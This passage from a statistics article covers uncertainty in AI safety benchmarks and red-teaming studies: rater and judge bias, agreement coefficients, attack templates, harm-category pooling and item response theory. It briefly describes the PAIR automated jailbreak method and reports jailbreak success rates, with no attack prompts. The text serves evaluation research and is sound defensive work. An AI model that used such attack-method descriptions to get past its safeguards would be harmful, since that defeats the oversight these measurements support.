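The third used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model succeeded either every time or never. A *beta-binomial* regression fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial one. The beta-binomial gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a flexible distribution between 0 and 1. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* reports a similar improvement on a mathematics competition and a benchmark for agents that use tools. The ranking of the agents hardly changed,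 but standard approaches had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. Attack success rates often cluster near 0% and 100% too, so this choice of distribution could matter for red-teaming.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) more directly compares ordinary intervals, a bootstrap of individual items, a bootstrap of whole clusters and hierarchical Bayesian regression, using question-answering benchmarks and an agentic one. The methods that ignored grouping gave biased estimates that could lead to false findings of a difference between AI models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the regression's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

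This is good evidence that hierarchical regression is more stable with little data. Some of that stability comes from priors and partial pooling, which make estimates vary less whether or not the estimates are accurate. Real benchmarks have no known true score, so stability alone doesn't show that the intervals have the right coverage. There is also still a case for clustered methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for small AI evaluations, still uses mostly non-Bayesian methods, though it accepts that one of its recommended intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods.

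Related prompts aren't always labelled as related, which is a problem for every method here. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray use *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent a text) to group prompts by similarity of meaning, then fit a hierarchical Bayesian regression to the groups. On benchmarks of resistance to attacks, this reduced the average error by 4% to 73%.

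### Choosing a method

Clustered standard errors and mixed-effects regressions both have problems when some workers contribute much more data than others. In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, a small group of workers made most of the attacks, so a standard error clustered on workers depends mostly on that group. A mixed-effects regression can give prolific workers less weight, but it usually assumes that all workers' effects have the same variance. Owen shows that if the most active workers vary more than the rest, a variance estimate that weights all workers equally will understate the variance of the overall average. The pigeonhole bootstrap doesn't assume equal variances.

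The objection to mixed-effects regression therefore holds for estimating a simple average, or the gap between two AI models, from a large study. When there are few raters, or the question is about individual prompts, the regression's extra assumptions provide information that the simpler methods can't. An analyst with enough data can also use both approaches, since a large disagreement between their intervals often points to a missing interaction.

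| Design or aim | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Several hundred independent prompts, one score each | Ordinary standard error | Rates near 0% or 100% |
| A few dozen independent prompts, one score each | Wilson or Bayesian interval | Hidden links between prompts |
| Many prompts with several replies or ratings each | Standard error clustered on prompts | Ignores differences between raters |
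| Two AI models tested on the same prompts | Paired differences by prompt | Few prompts on which the AI models differ |
| Many prompts crossed with many raters | Two-way clustering or pigeonhole bootstrap | Too few raters |
| Few raters, very uneven data, or estimates for single prompts | Mixed-effects regression, preferably Bayesian | Missing interactions, a poor prior or the wrong distribution |

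## Human raters and automated judges as sources of variation

Two-way clustering widens a margin of error to allow for differences between raters, but it doesn't show how the raters differ. This matters because only some kinds of difference cancel out of a comparison between two AI models.

### Severity, ordering and inconsistency

A severe rater consistently gives higher harm scores than other raters. Raters can also rank replies differently, for example if one considers drug advice worse than insults and another thinks the opposite. And a rater can be inconsistent, giving the same reply a 2 one day and a 4 the next.

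When raters score each reply only once, an analyst can estimate how severe each rater is but cannot distinguish a rater's unusual opinion about a single reply from a slip. Separating the two requires the same rater to score the reply again, preferably after forgetting the first score.

Suppose nine raters score 300 replies from each of two AI models on a scale from 1 to 5, and their scores for the same reply have a variance of 0.5. If that variance comes entirely from one source, the raters add the following to the standard errors for a claim about raters in general:

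| Source of the variance | One AI model's average | Gap between the two AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.24 | 0 |
| Ordering (raters harsher on one AI model) | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Inconsistency | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Rater severity again cancels out of the gap between AI models. Inconsistent scoring and differences of opinion about single replies average out over the 2,700 scores for each model. But if some raters dislike one model's style, having them score more of its replies won't reduce the error this causes.

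### What agreement coefficients leave out

Many studies report an agreement coefficient instead of these variances. Most coefficients have the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC2 differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement.

For numerical scores, alpha is close to the intraclass correlation, with replies as the groups. If the replies in the example have a variance of 1, alpha is about 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 in all three rows of the table, although the raters' contribution to the standard error of the gap ranges from 0 to 0.33. Alpha also depends on how much the replies vary. If the same raters scored a more uniform set with a variance of 0.25, alpha would fall to 0.33 even if they rated in the same way.

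In the bilingual study, Ford and colleagues report an alpha of 0.533 and an AC2 of 0.874 for the same ratings. (The paper's text gives the AC2 as 0.974, but 0.874 is the figure in its table and fits the values there for text-only and image prompts, 0.869 and 0.878.) They attribute the low alpha to the rarity of harmful replies. A simpler case with two raters and 100 replies shows how this works:

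| Both say harmful | Both say harmless | Raters disagree | Agreement | Kappa | Gwet's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92 | 6 | 94% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 47 | 47 | 6 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

When each rater calls only 5% of replies harmful, expected chance agreement is 9.5% under Gwet's formula but 90.5% under kappa, which leaves raters little room to do better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha behaves much like kappa here. The choice of coefficient can reverse a comparison of agreement between models. Alpha was higher for ratings of Qwen Omni than of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.596 against 0.439), but Gwet's AC2 was lower (0.713 against 0.964).

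Rarity probably isn't the whole explanation. Alpha was 0.785 for the English panel and 0.670 for the Spanish panel, but 0.533 overall. Percentage agreement was also lower overall (65.7%) than in English (70.7%) or Spanish (73.7%). An average over all replies can't be lower than the averages for both languages, so the overall figures almost certainly also compare English raters with Spanish raters, who read different replies. Some of the disagreement measured by the overall alpha would then come from differences between the replies, not between the raters.

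Ganguli and colleagues report a kappa of 0.32 for judgements of attack success in Anthropic's 2022 dataset. This is low, but it doesn't show whether some reviewers were more lenient or whether they disagreed about particular attacks.

### Whether raters should count as a random sample

If a safety claim is about what people in general would consider harmful, the argument for treating prompts as a sample applies to raters too.

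Raters are treated as fixed, however, when the panel itself has the authority to decide the question. A company's policy team, for example, decides what its policy forbids, so a claim that replies break the policy according to that team doesn't depend on what another team would have said.

Clinicians are an intermediate case, because they have authority but another group of clinicians could have done the same work. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, recruited 43 US mental health clinicians and trainees. The participants played fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message, to an open AI model called OLMo-2-32b. After each reply, they marked whether it contained certain elements of good clinical practice. The study collected 829 replies, each annotated only by the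 participant who had written the prompt. A logistic mixed-effects regression gave these variances:

| Element of the reply | Between participants | Between the 35 scripted statements |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the risk | 1.99 | 0.05 |
| Names a specific source of help | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Invites further conversation | 2.01 | 0.65 |

A variance of 1.99 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.41 on the logit scale. If a typical participant marked the risk as acknowledged in 50% of replies, a participant one standard deviation above that would do so in 80%.

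Each participant put the scripted statements into their own words and saw different replies, so this variation doesn't show how much clinicians disagree about the same reply. Judd and colleagues expect most of the variance to come from how people interpreted the annotation instructions, but the design can't confirm that. In an earlier study, three clinicians applied the same criteria to the same replies and agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.73 and a lowest value of 0.64, for acknowledging risk. Having a second clinician annotate some of the 829 replies would help separate differences in judgement from differences in prompt-writing.

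The variance between participants also affects the study's main result, that the AI model became less likely to invite further conversation as clients disclosed more. For a message about self-injury, the estimated probability fell from 5% at the start to 0.8% on the seventh turn. These figures are for a typical participant and a typical statement. Converted to averages, as with Van Doren and Ford's figures, they become about 11% and 3%, which is a proportionally smaller decline.

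### When disagreement reflects different values

A random effect for raters treats them as scattered around one average, and that average may not be what we want to know. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 US raters each judged the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and people trying to provoke it. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, leaving 104 judgements of each conversation.

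Safety experts had also labelled every conversation. Their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. The experts were clearly stricter, but that alone can't explain the 4%. Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, also compare expert labels with crowd ratings of 350 conversations, and note that conclusions may depend on who judges safety and who defines it.

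Raters' backgrounds can matter too. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answers cheerfully. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A majority vote would record the conversation as unsafe and omit this difference. The 34-point gap has a margin of error of about ±26 points, and the researchers chose the example to illustrate their argument, so it can't establish a general pattern.

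In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted Bayesian multilevel regressions to about 101,000 judgements by 252 raters in the United States and India. They found that the effects of race and gender depended on each other, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. Every racial or ethnic group gave more "unsafe" ratings to more harmful conversations, and this effect was especially strong among South Asian and Indigenous raters. The finding for Indigenous raters is tentative because there were only ten of them.

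Regressions like these let an analyst estimate a separate rate for each group and treat raters as a sample only within their group. To get an overall rate, the analyst must then choose how to weight the groups. The DICES panel deliberately included similar numbers of Asian, Black, Latine and White raters, so a simple average of its ratings doesn't represent the US population. Statistics can't settle whether a developer should give more weight to the people a reply is most likely to hurt.

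This approach assumes the disagreement is sincere. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge they can't yet fully separate differences in belief from careless rating or unclear questions. Asking people to rate some conversations twice would help, since a sincere opinion should usually persist. Removing raters for disagreeing is riskier. Homan and colleagues used unusually frequent disagreement as one of three warning signs, then inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing 31 raters in all. The inspection matters because an automatic rule could remove a minority view and make the remaining raters look more alike than people really are.

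### When language and panel change together

In Ford and colleagues' bilingual study, each language had its own panel of nine raters, so any difference between the languages could be a difference between the panels. The harm regression gives these odds ratios for a higher harm rating in Spanish than in English:

| AI model | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.06 | 0.66 to 1.71 |
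| GPT-5 | 0.55 | 0.34 to 0.86 |
| Pixtral Large | 0.39 | 0.24 to 0.61 |
| Qwen Omni | 1.33 | 0.86 to 2.16 |

The intervals are much wider than those for comparisons between AI models in one language, because differences in severity between the panels don't cancel. Their width implies a standard error of about 0.24 on the logit scale. If individual raters' severity has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two panels of nine has a standard error of σ√(2/9), so σ is about 0.5, a figure the paper doesn't report directly. With that σ, a rater one standard deviation harsher than average has 1.6 times the odds of giving a higher score.

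The intervals allow for chance differences between panels but assume that both come from a population with the same average severity. The researchers chose the nine English raters from a pool of 12 to match the Spanish panel in age and gender, but the panels could still differ culturally in what they consider harmful. If Mexican raters were generally more lenient by 0.3 on the logit scale, all four odds ratios would be 0.74 times their correct values. Correcting for this would raise GPT-5's odds ratio to 0.75, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.16, which would remove the evidence that it is safer in Spanish. Pixtral Large's would rise to 0.52, and its interval would still exclude 1.

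Ford and colleagues point out that AC2 was similar in the two panels, at 0.908 and 0.916. This is evidence against one panel being much less consistent than the other, but AC2 does not measure severity. Raters within each panel could agree perfectly even if one panel scored every reply a point higher than the other.

They also argue, correctly, that uniform leniency can't explain why role-play attacks became less effective in Spanish while attacks using a harmful image became more effective. But a panel that was stricter about images and more lenient about role play could produce the same pattern. To check, researchers could have bilingual raters score both sets of replies, or have both panels score a translated sample.

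### Why more data doesn't remove a judge's bias

Automated judges can differ from each other in the same three ways as people. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that judges can favour their own model family, longer answers, certain styles or particular keywords.

Many red-teaming studies use only one judge, as Feffer and colleagues did. The variance between judges can't be estimated from one judge's ratings, and the same is true of prompts when there is only one. The usual variance formula divides by the number of judges minus one, which is zero here. A Bayesian regression would still produce an estimate, but it would come almost entirely from the prior.

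The error in a measured success rate has several parts:

error = bias shared by all judges + this judge's own bias + random error

Collecting more replies reduces only the random error. Using more judges reduces the influence of each judge's own bias, but not of a bias they share, for example because they run on the same AI model. A shared bias can be detected only by comparing the judgments with something else, such as careful human labels.

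Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, made that comparison for six automated evaluators. Five ran on the same AI model, so differences between those five came mainly from their instructions and scoring procedures. On 400 replies labelled by people, the *F1 score*, which combines the share of successes found with the share of reported successes that were real, ranged from 81.2% for JailbreakBench to 92.5% for JADES. JADES was also the best on another dataset. (The 400 replies come from the same paper as JADES, so the two may share assumptions about what counts as success.)

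Even JADES could mislead. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes, and its published scores imply that it recognised about 90% of the real ones. If those error rates also held for an AI model that attacks break 5% of the time, the measured rate would be

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.058 = 10%

or twice the true rate. With 100,000 replies the estimate would settle very precisely on 10%. The inflation would be smaller if most replies were plain refusals, which are easier to classify. An analyst who knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true rate, but they need to come from human labels on similar replies.

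### Estimating bias alongside the results

In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute show how to study graders and the AI models they grade in one regression. They use a Bayesian cumulative logit model with effects for the grader, the AI model and the test item. An interaction between grader and AI model shows whether an automated grader favours AI models from its own family, and one between grader and item shows whether graders disagree about particular items. Another term can measure how strongly each grader prefers longer answers.

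When there are several people and several automated judges, each grader's severity comes from a distribution for its type:

severity of grader k ~ Normal(μ, σ²), with separate values of μ and σ for humans and automated judges

The difference between the two values of μ shows whether automated judges are generally harsher than people, and each σ measures how much graders of that type vary. The example has only three graders of each type, too few to estimate σ well.

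The framework can also help explain why an agreement coefficient is low. In one example, alpha is below zero, mostly because graders differ in severity, which an analyst can correct. The regression shows that people give consistently higher scores than automated judges, and that graders hardly differ in how they treat particular questions. When Dubois and colleagues simulate new scores with each grader's severity removed, alpha rises substantially.

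All the data in these examples are invented, so the results illustrate the method but don't measure how biased real judges are. The method also needs human scores for comparison, and it can't detect a mistake that people and automated judges both make.

### Swapping scorers and swapping prompts

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much real scoring methods differ. They separated each of five safety benchmarks into its prompts and its *scorer*, meaning the judge together with its instructions, scale and threshold, then applied every scorer to every prompt set for 13 open AI models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers were applied to the same answer, so randomness in the answers can't explain differences between scorers.

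The scorers sometimes disagreed widely. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer judged 97% of replies unsafe, while the other four scorers judged 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. That scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, so the researchers left it out of analyses that needed to distinguish between AI models.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated the standard deviation of each AI model's unsafe rate when they changed only the scorer, and again when they changed only the prompt set. The median was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompt sets. Scorers mattered more for eight of the 13 AI models, and a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.05. The researchers call this contrast "suggestive rather than conclusive" because the sample is small.

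The result is consistent with the large variation between prompts in the bilingual study. Each prompt set's rate is an average over many prompts, so most of the differences between single prompts cancel out. A scorer's strictness doesn't cancel because it affects the score of every reply. The comparison of five scorers also can't show which part of a scorer matters. Three of them used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, with different instructions and scales, while the other two changed the judge as well.

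Some of the disagreement changed the ranking of AI models, which could not happen if scorers differed only by a uniform amount in severity. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest under every combination, but an AI model fine-tuned for finance moved by as many as nine places. Rankings from different benchmarks were similar for fraud and adult content, but much less similar for privacy, political campaigning and hate. Refusals that went on to explain the topic were among the replies scorers disagreed about most.

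These scorers are a poor fit for a random effect because they differ by design. One flags any reply that raises an ethical concern, while another requires specific harmful details. Averaging their results would give a rate that matches neither definition. Reporting a separate rate for each scorer is more informative, and random effects are better reserved for judges that apply the same definition.

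## Scenarios, attack templates and other factors with few levels

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared only five scorers, which is too few to show how much scorers in general differ. Attack templates, harm categories and languages raise the same problem, because a study can have thousands of prompts but only five templates or two languages.

These factors form a layer above the prompts. A *scenario* is the harmful request or situation behind a prompt, and several prompts can express the same scenario. In the bilingual study, each scenario had several versions, so prompts were nested within scenarios. An *attack template* is a reusable frame, such as a role-play story, into which a red-teamer inserts different requests.

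*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), written for the industry consortium MLCommons, tested eight open-weight AI models on 24 basic requests from each of 11 harm categories. Each model received every request first unchanged and then rewritten with each of 11 attacks. The requests are nested within categories but crossed with attacks.

When every scenario goes through every template once, the prompt effect uᵢ in the crossed regression splits into a template effect, a scenario effect and an effect of the particular combination. With H templates and S scenarios, and leaving aside randomness in replies and ratings, the average has variance

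σ²(template)/H + σ²(scenario)/S + σ²(combination)/(HS)

Adding scenarios shrinks the second and third parts but leaves the first unchanged.

### Predicting a sixth template

Suppose a team combines 200 scenarios with five templates to make 1,000 prompts, and tries each prompt once. The templates succeed in 8%, 12%, 18%, 27% and 35% of attempts, which average 20%. Treating the prompts as independent gives a 95% margin of error of ±2.5 points. But the five rates have a standard deviation of 11 points, so the average for templates of this kind has a standard error of 11/√5 = 4.9 points. With only five templates, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78, and the margin is ±14 points.

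A prediction for a sixth template is even less certain, because the new template will have its own difference from the average. On the logit scale, the five templates average −1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.73. The 95% range for a sixth is −1.5 ± 2.78 × 0.73 × √(1 + 1/5), which converts to success rates from 2% to 67%. With 10,000 prompts from the same five templates, the range would still be about 2% to 66%. Both ranges assume that the sixth template comes from the same population as the first five, which is doubtful if attackers design it to get past defences against them.

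Templates can also succeed on different requests. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested PAIR, an automated method in which an AI attacker keeps revising a prompt in response to the target's replies. After three rounds against Mistral-7B, PAIR's three templates for the attacker's instructions had succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of 100 harmful requests, and at least one had succeeded on 88%. The combined figure would have been 69% if the weaker templates had succeeded only where the best one did, and 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 = 93% if the three had succeeded independently. The observed 88% is much closer to the figure for independence, and a defender who blocked only the requests on which the best template succeeded would miss 19 others. Some of the extra coverage may come from chance, however, because the researchers ran a single stream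 of attacks per template, and running one template three times would probably also have succeeded on more requests than running it once.

### How uncertain the spread is

If J level effects come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and s is their observed standard deviation, then (J − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. Solving for σ gives a 95% interval:

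| Number of levels | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 × s | 32 × s |
| 3 | 0.5 × s | 6.3 × s |
| 5 | 0.6 × s | 2.9 × s |
| 10 | 0.7 × s | 1.8 × s |
| 20 | 0.8 × s | 1.5 × s |

For the five templates, the estimate of 0.73 is therefore compatible with true values from 0.44 to 2.1. These limits assume that the study measured each template's effect exactly, so real intervals are wider.

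The standard deviation among the five tested templates can be estimated much more precisely than the standard deviation in the population they come from. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, notes this difference in precision for factors with few levels. Adding more prompts per template improves the estimate for the tested templates but hardly helps with the one for the population.

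Likelihood fitting can also estimate a variance as exactly zero, which software reports as a "singular fit". Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated studies of plant height on two to eight mountains and often got this result when there were few mountains, even though the mountains differed. An analyst who takes the zero literally will treat every prompt as independent evidence about templates in general.

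### Fixed effects, priors and sensitivity analysis

One option is to give each template a fixed effect, so the analyst gets five separate estimates without having to estimate a spread. *Fixed-effects model*, a 2020 paper on combining a small number of medical studies, similarly recommends this approach because most methods can't reliably estimate the variance between a few studies. The drawback is that fixed effects can't predict results for new groups, as *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* points out.

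Ecologists often switch to fixed effects when a factor has fewer than five levels. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, found little evidence for this rule and simulated 90,000 datasets with three, five or ten sites. Having few sites did not noticeably bias the estimated effects of other predictors, whether the regression treated sites as fixed or random effects. But those predictors varied within each site, so the result may not apply to a property that is the same for every prompt from a template.

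Oberpriller and colleagues recommend starting with random effects, switching to fixed effects if the fit is singular, and designing studies with at least eight levels. In their simulations, ignoring the grouping factor, mountain, was far worse than modeling it as either random or fixed. When the effect of temperature varied between mountains, a regression that omitted mountain gave false positives 20% of the time, rising to 80% when the variation was larger.

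A prior can rule out implausible spreads. In Gelman's analysis of coaching programmes for a school test, a standard deviation above 100 points between schools was unrealistic. A flat prior worked well with eight schools, but with only three, the posterior had a long tail of unrealistically high values. A prior that mildly downweighted large values removed most of that tail. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours a unit half-normal prior, the positive half of a bell curve with standard deviation 1. On the logit scale, this puts about 95% of the prior probability on standard deviations below 2.

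The result then depends heavily on the prior, so the analyst should show how it changes under different priors. For the sixth template in the example, fixing the standard deviation between templates at 0.5 gives a predicted success rate of 7% to 39%. A value of 1 gives 3% to 65%, and a value of 2 gives 0.3% to 94%. The data from five templates are compatible with all three values.

### The experiment on red-teaming instructions

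Feffer and colleagues built their 45 instruction sets from five templates of a different kind, the instructions from human red-teaming exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each template for three risk domains (autonomy, physical and psychological harm) and three levels of detail in naming the risk. The AI attacker refined its attacks with PAIR. The five open-weight targets gave 20,812 usable replies.

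| Property of the instructions | Share of attempts that succeeded | How the property varied |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in naming the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% | Assigned by the researchers |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | Recorded after rewriting |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | Constant within each template |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | Constant within each template |

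All four properties were statistically significant in a logistic mixed-effects regression. The random intercepts had variances of 0.074 for the target AI model, 0.046 for the risk domain and 0.021 for the template. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of risk domain matters nearly as much as the choice of target model.

Three domains and five targets are too few to support that comparison. For normal data with these numbers of levels, the true variance between targets could be anywhere from a twenty-fourth of the variance between domains to 17 times as large. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target, the estimated variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035. The standard deviation rose from 0.27 to 1.74, far above the upper limit of about 0.8 that a chi-squared interval based on the first five targets would have given. The frontier model evidently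 didn't belong to the same population as the other five, so no calculation based on them could have predicted its resistance.

### Five templates as the evidence about examples and definitions

The 0.021 for templates is also easy to misread, because it is only the variance left after the regression has accounted for examples and definitions. These two properties belong to whole templates:

| Template | Examples | Definitions |
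|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes |
| KAIST | No | No |
| Gray Swan | No | No |

The evidence about examples therefore comes from comparing two templates that have them with three that don't. There are ten ways to pick two templates out of five, so even if the two with examples had the highest success rates, a random pair would do as well 10% of the time. The same applies to definitions. The groups also differ in other ways. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute's template is more than twice as long as any other. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may explain part of both effects.

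The researchers repeated the experiment with a frontier model as the attacker and found success rates pointing in the same directions. But the variance between templates was ten times as large, at 0.207, and neither examples (p = 0.083) nor definitions (p = 0.182) remained significant in likelihood-ratio tests. They attributed this to overlap between these properties and the template effect, removed the template effect from the regression, and then found p < 0.001 for both. Removing it doesn't solve the problem, because the regression then treats 15,807 replies as separate evidence about properties of only five templates, and using a new attacker doesn't add templates.

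The regression also has no random effect for the 45 individual instruction sets, each of which supplied about 460 replies. An odd phrase in one rewritten set could raise or lower all of its results. Suppose sets differ by a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logit scale for unmodeled reasons. Each level of detail covers 15 sets, so this variation adds a standard error of √(2 × 0.2²/15) = 0.07 to a comparison of two levels. The raw rates for low and medium detail differ by only 0.16 on the logit scale, with a sampling error of about 0.045. The combined standard error is 0.086, which leaves the difference just short of significance.

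The researchers assigned the level of detail and crossed it with every template, so differences between templates can't explain its effect. But the effect was inconsistent across domains. As detail increased, success fell from 14.6% to 13.1% to 12.5% for physical harm, while for psychological harm it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. An analysis of variance on the logits of the nine rates, which compares the average effect of detail with its inconsistency between domains, gives F = 0.6, and significance would require 6.9. Each domain also had only one risk description per level, so the topic changed along with the detail. For autonomy harm, the medium-detail description was about copyright and the high-detail one was a request for a passage from a particular novel.

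The evidence on length is weaker because length was not experimentally assigned. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better in the regression, which suggests that length is correlated with the other properties.

Feffer and colleagues' broader conclusion, that instructions can change red-teaming results, is better supported, because they assigned the risk descriptions and some of the differences between descriptions are large compared with the sampling error. Testing the advice to include examples and leave out definitions would require a different experiment, with perhaps 20 templates, each written in versions with and without examples and definitions.

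### Whether to pool harm categories

Harm categories are usually few as well, and their rates can differ widely. In Yucel and colleagues' Maple benchmark, the share of unsafe replies to the unchanged requests ranged from 1.56% in one category to 20.31% in another. With eight AI models and 24 requests per category, these are 3 and 39 of 192 replies. A single AI model has only 24 replies per category, so a category with no unsafe replies has a Wilson interval from 0% to 14%. Partial pooling stabilizes the estimates for such small cells, but it can also make a dangerous category look safer than it is.

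Suppose a team tests one AI model on 24 prompts in each of 11 categories, and 19 of the 264 attempts succeed, or 7.2%. The category rates have a variance of 0.0049, and chance variation within categories would produce about 0.0027 of that. The remaining 0.0022 is the variance between categories, so each category's own rate gets a weight of 0.0022/0.0049 = 0.45.

| Successes out of 24 | Number of categories | Category's own rate | Pooled estimate |
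|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 1 | 25% | 15.2% |

Pooling improves the estimates for the two categories with no successes, since a true rate of zero is unlikely. But if the team delays release when any category exceeds 20%, pooling pulls the worst category's estimate below the threshold. With 240 prompts per category and the same success rates, the worst category's pooled estimate would be 24%, so this risk is greatest when data are scarce.

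The worst category doesn't seem to come from the same population as the other ten. Those ten had 13 successes in 240 attempts, or 5.4%. At that rate, a category would have six or more successes in 24 attempts only about once in 700 times. Even among 11 categories, one would rarely have that many by chance.

Medical statisticians face the same problem in *basket trials*, which test one cancer drug on several types of tumour. According to *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility*, if they pool all the patients, the tumour types with the most patients dominate the result, which may describe none of the types well. *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* describes a compromise in which each tumour type has some probability of belonging to the common population and is otherwise estimated separately.

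A simplified version for the worst category assumes that this category either shares the others' 5.4% rate or has its own rate, with a flat prior between 0% and 100%. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, the data give a 97% probability that the category has its own rate, and its estimated rate is 26%. If the initial probability that it has its own rate is only 10%, the data raise that probability to 78% and the estimate is 22%. Both estimates are above the team's limit.

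For release decisions, there is a good case for giving each harm category a fixed effect. Developers choose the categories deliberately and want to know about each one, so they don't need to generalise to others. They also often have reason to expect differences between categories, for example because they trained the AI model more heavily against weapons requests than against defamation. Underestimating the risk from weapons requests is worse than overestimating the risk from defamation, and partial pooling does not account for this. When a category has too few prompts for a useful estimate of its own, collecting more prompts in that category is safer than pooling.

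## Item response theory applied to safety benchmarks

School exams have the same crossed structure as red-teaming data, because every pupil answers every question. Psychologists analyse such tests with item response theory (IRT), which explains each answer by a hidden trait of the person and by properties of the question, or *item*. In a safety benchmark, AI models replace pupils and prompts replace questions. Refusing a harmful request usually counts as a correct answer.

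### The Rasch model

The simplest version is the Rasch model:

logit(probability that AI model j responds safely to prompt i) = θⱼ − bᵢ

θⱼ is the AI model's *ability*, which here means its tendency to respond safely, and bᵢ is the prompt's *difficulty*. When the two are equal, the AI model responds safely half the time.

The Rasch model is the earlier crossed regression with most of its terms removed, including those for raters, individual replies and prompt-by-model interactions. The regression predicted harmful replies and the Rasch model predicts safe ones, so the ability θⱼ is −βⱼ and the difficulty bᵢ is the prompt effect uᵢ. In the earlier worked rating, βⱼ was −2.0 and uᵢ was +1.5. The ability is therefore 2.0 and the difficulty 1.5, which gives a 62% probability of a safe reply and matches the 38% chance of a harmful one in the earlier table. De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues, in *The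 Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*, show how to fit such models with ordinary mixed-effects software.

### Discrimination and item information

In the Rasch model, the gap between two AI models is the same on every prompt on the logit scale. The two-parameter model lets it vary:

logit(probability of a safe reply) = aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)

The *discrimination* aᵢ measures how sharply a prompt separates safer AI models from less safe ones. If a prompt has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2, AI models with abilities 0 and 1 respond safely 27% and 73% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 44% and 56%.

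Discrimination is therefore a restricted kind of prompt-by-model interaction. If every prompt's discrimination is positive, the AI model with the higher ability is more likely to respond safely to each prompt, so the two-parameter model cannot represent a role-play prompt that works only on the generally safer of two AI models.

*Item information* measures how much one response tells us about ability:

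information = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the probability of a safe reply. It is largest, at a²/4, when difficulty equals ability. The information from different prompts adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1/√(total information). For a prompt with a = 2 and b = 1:

| Ability of the AI model | Probability of a safe reply | Information | Standard error from 25 such prompts |
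|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.75 |

The prompt is 14 times as informative about the weakest of these AI models as about the safest. Reducing the prompt's discrimination from 2 to 0.5 would divide its peak information by 16.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test uses these formulas to choose prompts one at a time. It starts from a guess at the AI model's ability, picks the most informative prompt for that ability, records the reply and updates the estimate. It then repeats the process with the new estimate, so safer AI models soon get harder prompts.

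Raw pass rates are useless for comparing AI models when each one is given prompts that it passes about half the time. Ability estimates account for prompt difficulty, which also helps whenever AI models have answered different prompts. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that simple averages can rank AI models badly when many results are missing and items differ in difficulty, and that the two-parameter model does better.

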